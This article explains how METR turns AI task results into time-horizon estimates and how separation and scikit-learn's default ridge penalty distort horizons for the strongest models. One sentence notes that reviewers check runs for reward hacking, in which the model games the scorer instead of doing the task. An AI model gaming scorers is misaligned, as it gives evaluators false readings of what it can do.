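# How penalized logistic fits distort estimates of frontier AI capability

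## How task results become a time horizon

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability in human working time. A model's 50% horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the 50% horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. These figures describe how hard a task each model can manage. They are often misread as the time a model can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

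METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by having it attempt a couple of hundred tasks, fitting a curve of success against task length, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a mid-range model, plenty of tasks fall on both sides of that length, so the data constrain the estimate well. For the strongest models, few tasks are longer than the estimated horizon, so the estimate also starts to depend on the statistician's choice of how to fit the curve.

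Many people act on these numbers, or at least argue from them. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their AI models need. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the horizon's growth rate in an economic model of whether AI research could accelerate itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's plot with helping prompt calls for a slowdown, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

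Overestimating an AI model's time horizon could lead a company to give it work it will fail at, while underestimating it could lead a developer to skip a safeguard. If every horizon were overestimated by the same factor, the estimated growth rate would still be correct, but if only the newest horizons were overestimated, progress would look faster than it is.

### Tasks, lengths and runs

METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity work that a program can score. Examples from Kwa and colleagues include picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data files after inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes), and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for a graphics chip (8 hours).

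Those times come from people where possible. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt the tasks under the same instructions as the AI model, with bonuses for success and speed. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours, where the ordinary average would give 2.5. Kwa and colleagues prefer this mean because human times are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and because it predicts the AI models' success better. If no human succeeded, or none tried, someone who knows the task estimates its length.

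Time horizons depend on how task lengths are estimated as well as on the fitted curve. METR discards failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, on which people often fail more than half the time. It also treats the resulting length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the failed human attempts counted, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

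METR next connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, and starts several independent runs on each task. Eight runs per task was typical in the data METR analyzed in March 2026, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running results page, gives six. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, applying a pass mark based on human performance when the scoring program returns a grade. Reviewers also check for reward hacking, in which the AI model games the scorer instead of doing the task, and rescore the runs where they find it.

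Eight runs on one task are a poor substitute for one run on each of eight tasks, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian measured the same tendency across 26 AI models. In 83 percent of the sets of runs on a single task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60 percent or so expected if runs were independent and METR's type of curve were right. The number of tasks, rather than the number of runs, therefore limits how precisely a horizon can be estimated. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in METR's public data for Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite METR introduced in January 2026, but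 only 193 to 228 tasks for each of the 20 AI models it analyzes on that suite.

METR groups similar tasks into families, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes, because an AI model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To stop big families from dominating, METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A task that is the only one in its family has weight 1. In a family of 16, each task has weight 1/4, so the whole family has weight 4, a compromise between counting all 16 tasks in full and counting the family once. The weights matter little, since METR found that dropping them changes time horizons by less than 10 percent.

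### The curve and its two numbers

METR now has, for each AI model, a list of task lengths with a success rate beside each. It describes the list with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task length, p is the predicted chance of success, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Undoing it shows what the formula assumes. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In log-odds the curve is a straight line:

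ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

With log t in base 2, the slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. A slope of 0.6 means that each doubling cuts the odds of success by about 45 percent. The larger β is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which the model goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing.

Both horizons follow by algebra. At p = 0.5 the odds are even and the log-odds are zero, which happens only when t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8 the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. Setting β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal to 1.386 and solving for t gives

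80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

An AI model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings below 4 hours. That is a factor of about 5, which gives 48 minutes. If the slope were 0.4, the 80% horizon would be 22 minutes. (METR writes the formula as h × (1/4)^(1/β) and uses natural logarithms throughout, which gives the same horizons but makes the slope 1.44 times as large.) Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling.

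Two numbers determine the entire curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR has conceded that better results on very hard tasks can lower an AI model's 80% horizon, because they make the curve flatter.

To choose h and β, METR uses maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a curve is the probability it assigns to the results that actually occurred, and the best curve is the one that makes this probability largest. In practice one maximizes its logarithm, which turns a product over tasks into a sum:

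log-likelihood = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

For each task, S is the share of runs that succeeded, p is the curve's prediction at that task's length, and w is the family weight. With weights, the sum is no longer strictly the log of a probability, but the fitting method is the same. Suppose 6 of 8 runs succeed, so S = 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 contributes −0.56, the best possible value. A prediction of 0.9 contributes −0.65, and one of 0.99 contributes −1.16, so confident predictions that turn out wrong lower the sum sharply. METR cannot tune p separately for each task because h and β set all the predictions at once, and a curve that fits the 10-minute tasks well may fit the 10-hour tasks badly.

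Nguyen and Fithian write the same line as α − β log₂ t, with an intercept α in place of h, which is more convenient for software. The horizon is then h = 2^(α/β), so anything that changes the estimate of the slope β also changes the horizon, unless the estimate of α changes in the same proportion.

The procedure borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests. Test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, which lets it fit each AI model separately. The results are easy to interpret, but the data on weaker AI models then don't help estimate a strong model's slope.

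### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

The suite behind the published horizons for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. They come from three collections:

- 66 software atomic actions, single steps that take a person less than a minute. METR wrote these to measure early AI models such as GPT-2.
- 157 tasks from HCAST, a broad set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, which supplies nearly everything from a minute upward.
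- 5 research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed rating of 8 hours.

METR staff timed the short actions themselves. Of the other 162 tasks, Tadepalli counts 96 whose length was measured on human attempts. The remaining 66, or 29 percent of the suite, have only an expert's estimate. The 96 measured tasks are mostly short. Half take less than about 25 minutes, three quarters take less than 1.3 hours, and only 15 take more than 4 hours.

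The suite has few long tasks. Thirty-one are rated at 8 hours or more, and humans timed five of those. The longest measured length is 18.5 hours, and no task in the suite exceeds 30 hours. These limits matter little for an AI model with a horizon of a few minutes. The following predictions, all with a slope of 0.6, show where they start to matter.

| Task length | 4-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon | 60-hour horizon |
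|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 50% | 76% |
| 30 hours | 15% | 37% | 65% |

An AI model with a 4-hour horizon fails most of the longest tasks, so METR can observe its success rate falling from near certainty to about 15%. A model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed in more than a third of its runs even on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite, so METR has no data for the lower part of the curve. A model with a 60-hour horizon would succeed more often than not at every length in the suite. Its fitted curve would still cross 50%, because a sloping logistic curve always does, but the crossing would be at twice the length of the longest task, and only the slope estimated from easier tasks would determine where.

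A handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured, at about 12 hours. When METR left out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are publicly available, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed Opus 4.6's high scores on the RE-Bench problems. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Five 8-hour tasks have a large effect because the suite has so few others that long. METR's published confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, reflect this sensitivity to the choice of tasks.

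On May 8, 2026, the day it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR attached a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." That threshold is sensible, though measurements don't abruptly become unreliable at 16 hours, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was below it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated METR's measurements with far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

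More long tasks would be the best remedy, but they are slow and expensive to build and time. Until they exist, the fitting method has to make up for the missing data, and it may do so in a way nobody chose. Much statistical software maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty that grows with the square of the slope. It does this because a very steep slope fitted to few results is often a product of luck, and because some data sets have no finite best slope. The Python library scikit-learn applies such a penalty to logistic fits unless the user turns it off, and METR's fits included one until a correction on March 3, 2026. At a given setting, the penalty on a given slope is the same however many tasks there are, so it affects the estimate most when the runs constrain the slope least.

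## When successes and failures hardly overlap

A logistic fit has a best slope only if an AI model's successes and failures overlap in task length, meaning that the model failed at least one task shorter than one it completed. Without such a pair, a steeper curve can always fit slightly better, so the maximum likelihood slope is infinite.

Statisticians call such data separated, and Albert and Anderson distinguished two forms of separation in 1984. In complete separation, every failure is on a longer task than every success. In quasi-complete separation, the same is true except at one threshold length, where there are both successes and failures. According to *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023), Albert and Anderson showed that data produce an infinite estimate if and only if they are separated.

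With many predictors, detecting separation requires linear programming. A horizon fit has only one predictor, task length, so comparing the shortest failed task with the longest completed one is enough. If the failed task is longer, the separation is complete. If they are the same length, it is quasi-complete. If the failed task is shorter, the data overlap and the slope is finite.

### Why the slope has no limit

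Suppose an AI model completes every 1-hour task and fails every 16-hour task, and a logistic curve crosses 50% at 4 hours, two doublings from each length. If the curve's slope is β per doubling, it gives both a success at 1 hour and a failure at 16 hours a probability of σ(2β). That probability is 77% for a slope of 0.6, 98% for a slope of 2, and 99.995% for a slope of 5. Raising β makes every observed result more probable, so no finite slope fits best. The log-likelihood rises toward zero, the value for a perfect prediction, without reaching it.

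Once the slope is steep enough, a curve that crosses at 2 hours, 12 hours or any other point between 1 and 16 hours predicts the results almost perfectly, so the horizon can lie anywhere in that gap. A support note for the statistics package SAS describes the shape of the curve in this region as "not identified". The statistics language R would put the horizon at 4 hours, the midpoint on the log scale, but only because its search starts from a symmetrical guess.

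### The two-length example

Quasi-complete separation does fix the horizon, though not in a sensible place. The following invented results show how. An AI model makes 40 runs on 1-hour tasks and 4 runs on 16-hour tasks:

| Task length | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 1 |

Here we treat the 44 runs as independent and weight them equally. The only failure is at 16 hours, where there are also successes, so the separation is quasi-complete. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (2019) describes a two-by-two table with one empty cell, like the one for these runs, as the simplest case of separation.

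The best possible curve would match both observed success rates, 100% at 1 hour and 75% at 16 hours. A rate of 75% means log-odds of ln 3, or 1.10. A rate of 100% means infinite log-odds, which a curve can reach at 1 hour only by being infinitely steep. If the curve passes through 75% at 16 hours, then β(log₂ h − 4) = 1.10, which gives

h = 16 × 2^(1.10/β)

As β grows, the exponent shrinks to zero and the horizon falls toward 16 hours. At gentler slopes, the curve cannot match both rates. The next table gives the highest-likelihood curve for each of several fixed slopes.

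| Slope | Predicted success at 1 hour | Predicted success at 16 hours | 50% horizon | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.1% | 94.0% | about 9,100 hours | −3.761 |
| 0.6 | 98.7% | 87.6% | 154 hours | −2.995 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 79.7% | 41 hours | −2.461 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 75.1% | 23.5 hours | −2.254 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 75.0% | 19.4 hours | −2.249 |
| infinite | 100% | 75% | 16 hours | −2.249 |

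The maximum likelihood fit is the bottom row, but the evidence for it is very weak. The log-likelihood is 0.75 higher with an infinite slope than with a slope of 0.6, which is typical of METR's fits. The results are therefore only about twice as probable under the infinite slope, yet the two curves have horizons of 16 hours and more than six days.

The 16-hour answer also depends little on the AI model's success rate on the 16-hour tasks. If it had succeeded in 1 run out of 4, or in 99 out of 100, the maximum likelihood horizon would still be 16 hours. In the limit, the curve passes through the observed success rate at 16 hours and goes straight up or down from there to 50%.

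Changing the outcome of a single run can change these results. If one of the forty 1-hour runs had failed, successes and failures would overlap, the slope would be 0.64, and the horizon would be 52 hours. If the failed 16-hour run had succeeded instead, there would be no failures, and any horizon above 16 hours would fit the data.

Real data sets can look much like this one. In early drug trials, statisticians use a logistic fit to estimate the highest dose that patients tolerate. They calculate this dose from the intercept and slope, as METR calculates a horizon, and it can lie beyond the doses tested. Röver, Ursino and colleagues (2021) list the results of 13 trials of the cancer drug sorafenib in *A straightforward meta-analysis approach for oncology phase I dose-finding studies*. In one trial, none of the 18 patients on the two lower doses had a reaction severe enough to count against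 the dose, while 2 of the 8 on the highest dose did.

### What software returns

Software searches for the maximum in steps. It stops when a step improves the fit by less than a set tolerance, or when it reaches the step limit. With separated data, this stopping rule determines the reported slope.

On the 44 runs of the two-length example, R's standard function for logistic fits, glm, stops after 21 steps without a warning, at a slope of 5.4 and a 50% horizon of 18.4 hours. A tolerance 100 times looser would give 19.3 hours. The 50% horizon moves little because it is approaching a limit, and an unsuspecting user might well accept it. The 80% horizon is a better clue that something is wrong, because at 15.4 hours it is barely shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter. The slope's standard error, which is in the thousands, is another clue.

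Stopping rules can matter far more than this. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated 10,000 data sets, some of them separated, each with eight observations and a true coefficient of 1.39. They discarded the fits that had not converged and averaged the rest. The average error ranged from 0.9 to 41, depending only on the convergence tolerance and the maximum number of steps.

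*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows how easily an analyst could misread such output. Its example is a survey about trips to a lake in Texas, analyzed in R. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it, so the true maximum likelihood coefficient for paying the fee was infinite. R returned 15.98 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, again without a warning. Someone who looked only at the p-value would conclude that the fee had nothing to do with visiting, although paying it predicted visits perfectly.

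Other packages handle separation differently:

- SAS and SPSS look for predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1 after several steps and print a warning. SAS still reports the numbers from its last step. Rusch and colleagues note that its check is not very reliable for quasi-complete separation.
- Stata drops the predictor responsible for quasi-complete separation and fits the rest. In a horizon fit that predictor is task length, so there would be no curve left.
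- The Python library statsmodels stops with an error if the separation is complete but does not check for the quasi-complete kind, according to its own page of *Pitfalls*. It also warns that a search may appear to have converged when the likelihood has settled but the coefficients have not.
- With the default penalty in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the user gets a finite and often plausible slope, whose size depends on the strength of the penalty.

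For a horizon, the scikit-learn result may be the most misleading, because it looks like an ordinary fit.

### Sparse data that are not separated

When successes and failures overlap only slightly, the maximum likelihood slope is finite but tends to be too steep, because log-odds are a curved function of the success rate. Suppose an AI model's true success rate at some length is 80%, so its log-odds are 1.39. If good luck raises the observed rate to 90%, the log-odds rise by 0.81, but if equally bad luck lowers it to 70%, they fall by only 0.54. The errors don't cancel, so the average estimate is too high. At a length where the true rate is 20%, the average estimate is too low by the same amount, so the line between the two points is too steep.

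For a success rate p estimated from n independent runs, the average error in the log-odds is approximately

(2p − 1) / (2n p(1 − p))

With 40 runs at each length, the bias is 0.047 at 80% and −0.047 at 20%, which makes the slope 3.4 percent too steep. With 80 runs, the slope is 1.7 percent too steep. *Adressing Separation* (Potts, Deutscher and Bergherr, 2026) shows that the main part of the bias in logistic fits is proportional to the inverse of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood peaks. Information grows in proportion to the number of independent observations, so the bias in logistic fits generally shrinks as one over the sample size.

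The bias depends mostly on the number of cases of the rarer outcome. In simulations where separation almost never occurred, van Smeden and colleagues found that coefficients were 7.8 percent too large on average when there were 15 to 30 such cases for each coefficient, 3.6 percent too large with 35 to 50, and 1.5 percent too large with 55 to 150. For a strong AI model the rarer outcome is failure, so a suite with hundreds of easy tasks can still leave the slope biased.

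A slope that is too steep usually makes a strong AI model's 50% horizon too short, since the curve drops to 50% sooner after the last informative tasks. The size of the error is harder to predict, because the horizon is a ratio of two uncertain estimates.

### Where AI tests run into these problems

Both problems are most likely at the extremes of capability. An AI model that completes everything except a few of the longest tasks produces data like the two-length example. An AI model that completes only some of the shortest tasks produces the reverse pattern, and maximum likelihood puts its 50% horizon at the length of those tasks. METR fits each AI model separately, so the slopes estimated for models in the middle of the range don't inform either fit.

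Small suites make separation more likely. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) reports 10,000 simulations of dose-finding trials in which the drug had no effect. Complete separation occurred in 18 percent of trials with 49 patients, 3.4 percent of those with 98, and none of those with 490. METR extended time horizons beyond software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Anyone who does the same with a few dozen tasks should check for separation before quoting a horizon. Separation can also occur in large samples. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation* describes infinite estimates in a fit with about 5.5 million observations, although it had 37 predictors.

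Successes and failures may overlap in the full data but not in every resampled copy. METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which refits the curve on many such copies. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the bootstrap creates each copy by drawing task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs. Each of the 79 families is missing from about 37 percent of the copies. If an AI model's failures all came from three families, about 5 percent of the copies would contain no failures. That is enough to affect a 95 percent interval, because its limits depend on the most extreme 5 percent of the refitted horizons.

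### Why repeated runs add so little

Running each task more times does little to solve these problems, because runs on the same task tend to have the same result. If the results of any two runs on a task have correlation ρ, then m runs provide as much information about the average success rate as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, eight runs are equivalent to about 1.8 independent runs, and a thousand runs are equivalent to less than two.

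Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous. If runs were independent, about 60 percent would be, since many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. The difference points to strong dependence. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, succeeded in every run on three of the five RE-Bench problems and in 86 percent of its runs on a fourth.

Some of this agreement may arise because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which a curve based only on length cannot capture. Whatever the cause, a ninth run on a task that the AI model has already completed eight times is very likely to be another success, so it adds little information about the model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred fit includes a correlation between runs on the same task, which reduces the influence of tasks with many runs.

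Data are also closer to separation when all runs on a task have the same result. Mixed results at two different lengths guarantee an overlap, because they include a failure on the shorter task and a success on the longer one. Unanimous results create an overlap only if the AI model fails every run on one task and completes a longer one. In the two-length example, the forty 1-hour runs might come from just five tasks and the four 16-hour runs from a single task. The example treats all 44 results as independent for simplicity, but in that case doing so would greatly overstate the evidence.

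### METR's suite is sparse at the top but not separated

METR's full data for Claude Opus 4.6 are not separated. The AI model failed some runs on tasks shorter than 15 minutes and completed most of its runs on 8-hour tasks, so no task length divides its successes from its failures. The maximum likelihood slope is therefore finite, and METR can calculate it without a penalty.

METR lacks tasks that the strongest AI models fail. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated". Saturation sets in gradually, whereas separation is either present or absent, so ruling out separation is little evidence that an estimate is good. An AI model that failed one five-minute task and completed all the others would have overlapping data and a finite slope, but its results would contain almost no information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

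The risk of an infinite slope is a good reason to use a penalty or prior on a small suite, or on bootstrap copies that may be separated. It does not justify penalizing the slope in METR's main fit for Opus 4.6, where the slope was already finite.

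## How a ridge penalty turns the fitted curve

A ridge penalty makes the fitted curve shallower than the data alone would, which can lengthen or shorten the horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 50%. The curve turns about one particular task length. If predicted success at that length is above 50%, flattening the curve moves the horizon to longer tasks, and if it is below 50%, to shorter ones.

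### What scikit-learn minimises

Write x for log₂ t and the curve as a straight line in log-odds, α − βx. By default, scikit-learn picks the α and β that minimise

½β² + C Σ w × loss

Each task's loss is the negative of its log-likelihood term in METR's fit, so minimising the second part alone would give the maximum likelihood curve. The first part is the penalty, which is 0.18 for a slope of 0.6 and 2 for a slope of 2. C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty, and its default value is 1. scikit-learn's user guide, *Linear Models*, divides the whole expression by C and by the sum of the weights, which makes the loss look like an average but doesn't change the best curve.

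Most of scikit-learn's solvers (search algorithms) leave the intercept α out of the penalty. The exception is liblinear, which penalizes the intercept too, a behaviour labelled "bad" in the guide's table. Liblinear was the default solver until version 0.22, so old code may penalize the intercept unintentionally.

Setting C to infinity switches the penalty off. Older code does this with penalty=None, an option that scikit-learn deprecated in version 1.8. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the change log of a release still in development in November 2026, a new setting, alpha, equal to 1/C, will replace C, which will be removed in version 1.14. The default alpha of 1 gives the same penalty as the current default, and alpha = 0 gives none. During the changeover, scikit-learn ignores alpha if the user has also set C to anything but its default.

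### The length about which the curve turns

The penalty does not apply to α, so the derivative of the total loss with respect to α, Σ w(p − S), must be zero at the best fit. Average predicted success therefore equals average observed success, however strong the penalty on the slope. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) state that this equality follows from leaving the intercept out of the penalty.

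Now change the slope by a small amount dβ. To keep the average where it was, α has to change as well, by some dα. The prediction at length x then changes by p(1 − p)(dα − x dβ), and the weighted sum of these changes must be zero. Solving for dα gives

dα = x̃ dβ, where x̃ = Σ w p(1 − p) x / Σ w p(1 − p)

The log-odds α − βx do not change at x = x̃, so the curve turns about this point. The pivot length is 2^x̃, where x̃ is the average of the log task lengths weighted by p(1 − p), and p is the predicted probability of success. This weight is 0.25 when predicted success is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so tasks that the AI model almost always completes hardly count unless there are very many of them.

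The effect on a horizon follows from the geometry of a straight line. Suppose the log-odds at the pivot are c. The line falls by β per doubling, so it reaches zero, and the curve reaches 50%, at c/β doublings beyond the pivot. Cutting β by a small fraction δ lengthens that distance by the same fraction:

change in log₂ horizon ≈ δ × (log₂ horizon − x̃)

The rule also holds for horizons at other success rates, such as 80%, since each is a point on the same line. The penalty lengthens horizons above the pivot length and shortens those below it.

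The table shows how this varies with capability for a hypothetical suite, whose tasks are spread evenly on the log scale from 1 minute to 30 hours, and hypothetical AI models that all have a slope of 0.6. The last two columns give the effect of a 10 percent cut in the slope, calculated from the rule.

| 50% horizon | Pivot length | Change in 50% horizon | Change in 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
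| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | −11% | −24% |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | −4% | −18% |
| 1 hour | 55 minutes | +1% | −14% |
| 4 hours | 2.4 hours | +5% | −10% |
| 16 hours | 5 hours | +12% | −4% |
| 60 hours | 7.3 hours | +23% | +5% |

For an AI model in the middle of the range, the suite has tasks both shorter and longer than its 50% horizon, so the pivot lies close to that horizon and the penalty distorts it little. The suite has no tasks longer than the 50% horizon of an AI model near the top, so the pivot falls at a much shorter task length than the horizon. This matches what METR found when it removed the penalty from its own fits. The penalty had shortened the 50% horizons of weak AI models, lengthened those of strong ones and changed those in between less. It had also generally made 80% horizons too short.

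The same penalty also cuts the slope itself by more for a strong AI model. Near the maximum likelihood slope, the log-likelihood falls off approximately as ½I times the squared distance from it, where

I = Σ w p(1 − p)(x − x̃)²

measures how much information the runs contain about the slope. Adding the penalty and minimising gives a fractional cut of about δ = 1/(1 + C × I). With 200 independent runs spread evenly over the imaginary suite, I is about 157 for the AI model with a 1-hour horizon and 34 for the one with a 60-hour horizon. At C = 1 the first slope shrinks by 0.6 percent and the second by 2.8 percent. Combined with the difference in distance from the pivot, this changes the 1-hour horizon by less than 0.1 percent and the 60-hour horizon by about 6 percent.

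### The two-length example with a penalty

The two-length example (40 successes in 40 runs at 1 hour, 3 in 4 at 16 hours) has an infinite maximum likelihood slope, so here the penalty has a real job to do. With x counted in doublings from 1 hour, the best penalized slope satisfies

β = C × 4 × (predicted successes at 16 hours − 3)

The 4 is the number of doublings between the two task lengths. A curve with a positive slope must therefore predict too many successes on the long tasks. At C = 1 it predicts 3.23 successes on the long tasks instead of 3, and 39.77 on the short tasks instead of 40, so the total of 43 is still correct. Penalized fits with a free intercept always err in this direction overall.

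| C | Slope | Pivot length | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | infinite | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 100,000 | 3.56 | 16.0 hours | 15.1 hours | 19.8 hours |
| 100 | 1.97 | 15.7 hours | 14.5 hours | 23.6 hours |
| 10 | 1.46 | 14.0 hours | 14.3 hours | 27.6 hours |
| 1 | 0.93 | 7.6 hours | 16.6 hours | 46.8 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.9 hours | about 350 hours | about 8,400 hours |

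As C falls from 100,000 to 1, the 50% horizon more than doubles, while the 80% horizon stays within about two and a half hours because it lies close to the pivot for most of that range. Someone who finds that the 80% horizon barely depends on C might wrongly conclude that the same is true of the 50% horizon.

The pivot moves toward 1 hour as the slope falls, because predicted success on the 1-hour tasks drops from near certainty to 99.4% and then 98.1%, and the forty runs there begin to affect the fit. The rule for small cuts in the slope therefore understates the effect of large ones. For a further 5% cut from the fit at C = 1, the rule gives a horizon of 51.3 hours and refitting the intercept gives 51.7. Going from C = 10 to C = 1 cuts the slope by 37%, and there the rule gives 35 hours while the actual fit gives 47.

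On these data, even C = 100,000 differs from no penalty. The user guide treats the two as equivalent, but that approximation is good only when the maximum likelihood slope is finite.

The coming change of name from C to alpha could cause mistakes, since a larger alpha means a stronger penalty, the reverse of C. An analyst who rewrites C = 10 as alpha = 10, instead of 0.1, makes the penalty a hundred times stronger. In the two-length example, this would raise the 50% horizon from 28 hours to 8,400, which is nearly a year of nonstop work.

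### What C = 1 amounts to

A value of C cannot be interpreted without knowing the unit of x, because the penalty depends on β, and β depends on that unit. For example, slopes of 0.6 per doubling, 0.87 per unit of natural log and 1.99 per factor of ten all describe the same curve, but their penalties are 0.18, 0.37 and 1.99.

The size of the data set also matters because the loss is a sum over rows, so doubling the number of rows has the same effect as doubling C. Livezey (2019), in *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1*, noted on scikit-learn's mailing list that copying a data set several times changes the fitted coefficient, although the copies contain no new information. Livezey was using a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, but the same happens with a squared penalty. Andreas Mueller, a scikit-learn developer, agreed that this was not ideal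 and thought the library had simply followed liblinear.

Summing the loss over rows is reasonable, however, because the penalty should matter less to the estimated slope as real data accumulate. Dividing the loss by the number of rows would keep the penalty equally influential no matter how much data there were. But for time horizons, the number of rows can overstate the amount of evidence. An analyst who enters eight runs per task as eight rows gets a penalty one eighth as strong as an analyst who enters one success rate per task, even though the extra runs may have added almost no information.

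Weights work the same way, since scikit-learn treats multiplying every weight by some constant as equivalent to multiplying C by it. In an unpenalized fit the constant makes no difference, so rescaling the weights to sum to one looks like harmless tidying. With a penalty it can be a disaster. All of these fits use the two-length example's success rates and C = 1:

| How the analyst enters the data | Equivalent C in the first fit | 50% horizon |
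|---|---|---|
| Length in doublings, each run with weight 1 | 1 | 47 hours |
| The same, with ten times as many runs | 10 | 28 hours |
| Length in natural logs | 0.48 | 80 hours |
| Length in base-10 logs | 0.09 | about 16,700 hours |
| Length in doublings, weights summing to 1 | 0.023 | roughly 20 billion years |

The last figure is too obviously wrong to be published, but with more data and a milder mistake, the error could be a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 and the result would look plausible.

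Measuring task length in minutes instead of hours doesn't change the fit when the intercept is unpenalized, because the switch only shifts x by a constant and α absorbs the shift. Liblinear penalizes the intercept as well as the slope, so the choice of unit changes the fit a great deal. In hours, with C = 1, the two-length example gives a slope of 0.35 and a 50% horizon of 178 hours. Average predicted success is 92 percent, compared with the 98 percent observed, so the pivot argument no longer applies. In minutes, the fitted curve slopes upward, predicting 96 percent success on the 1-hour tasks and 99 percent on the 16-hour tasks. The intercept is now the log-odds of success on a 1-minute task, and a sensible downward curve would put it near 10.6, which would add 56 to the penalty. A rising curve fits the one failure badly but has a lower total of penalty and loss. Liblinear's intercept_scaling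 setting weakens this effect, and scikit-learn plans to remove the solver in version 1.12.

Scikit-learn's *RFC New parameters for penalties in LogisticRegression* proposes replacing C with alpha, but that will not settle the question of scale either. One participant in the discussion warned that alpha already has two meanings elsewhere in the library, because some linear fits scale the penalty by the sum of the weights and others do not.

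### The dispute over having a default

The scikit-learn user guide says that applying a penalty by default is "common in machine learning but not in statistics", and the default has surprised statisticians for years. In *Suggestion*, an issue-tracker thread requesting an unpenalized option, several users with a statistics background said the default was hard to notice and, at the time, awkward to turn off. One maintainer replied that interest in the coefficients themselves belonged to statistical analysis, which was not the library's focus, and questioned how useful coefficients were if a little regularization changed them.

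The default penalty is mostly harmless for a classifier. Every curve in the two-length example, from an infinite slope to a slope of 0.30, predicts that success is more likely than not at both lengths, so a classifier would give the same answers with any of them. But a time horizon is a ratio of coefficients, often extrapolated beyond the longest task, and it can change by a factor of hundreds across those same fits. The maintainer's question is still fair to ask about a horizon, because if a mild penalty changes it a lot, the runs did not determine it very well.

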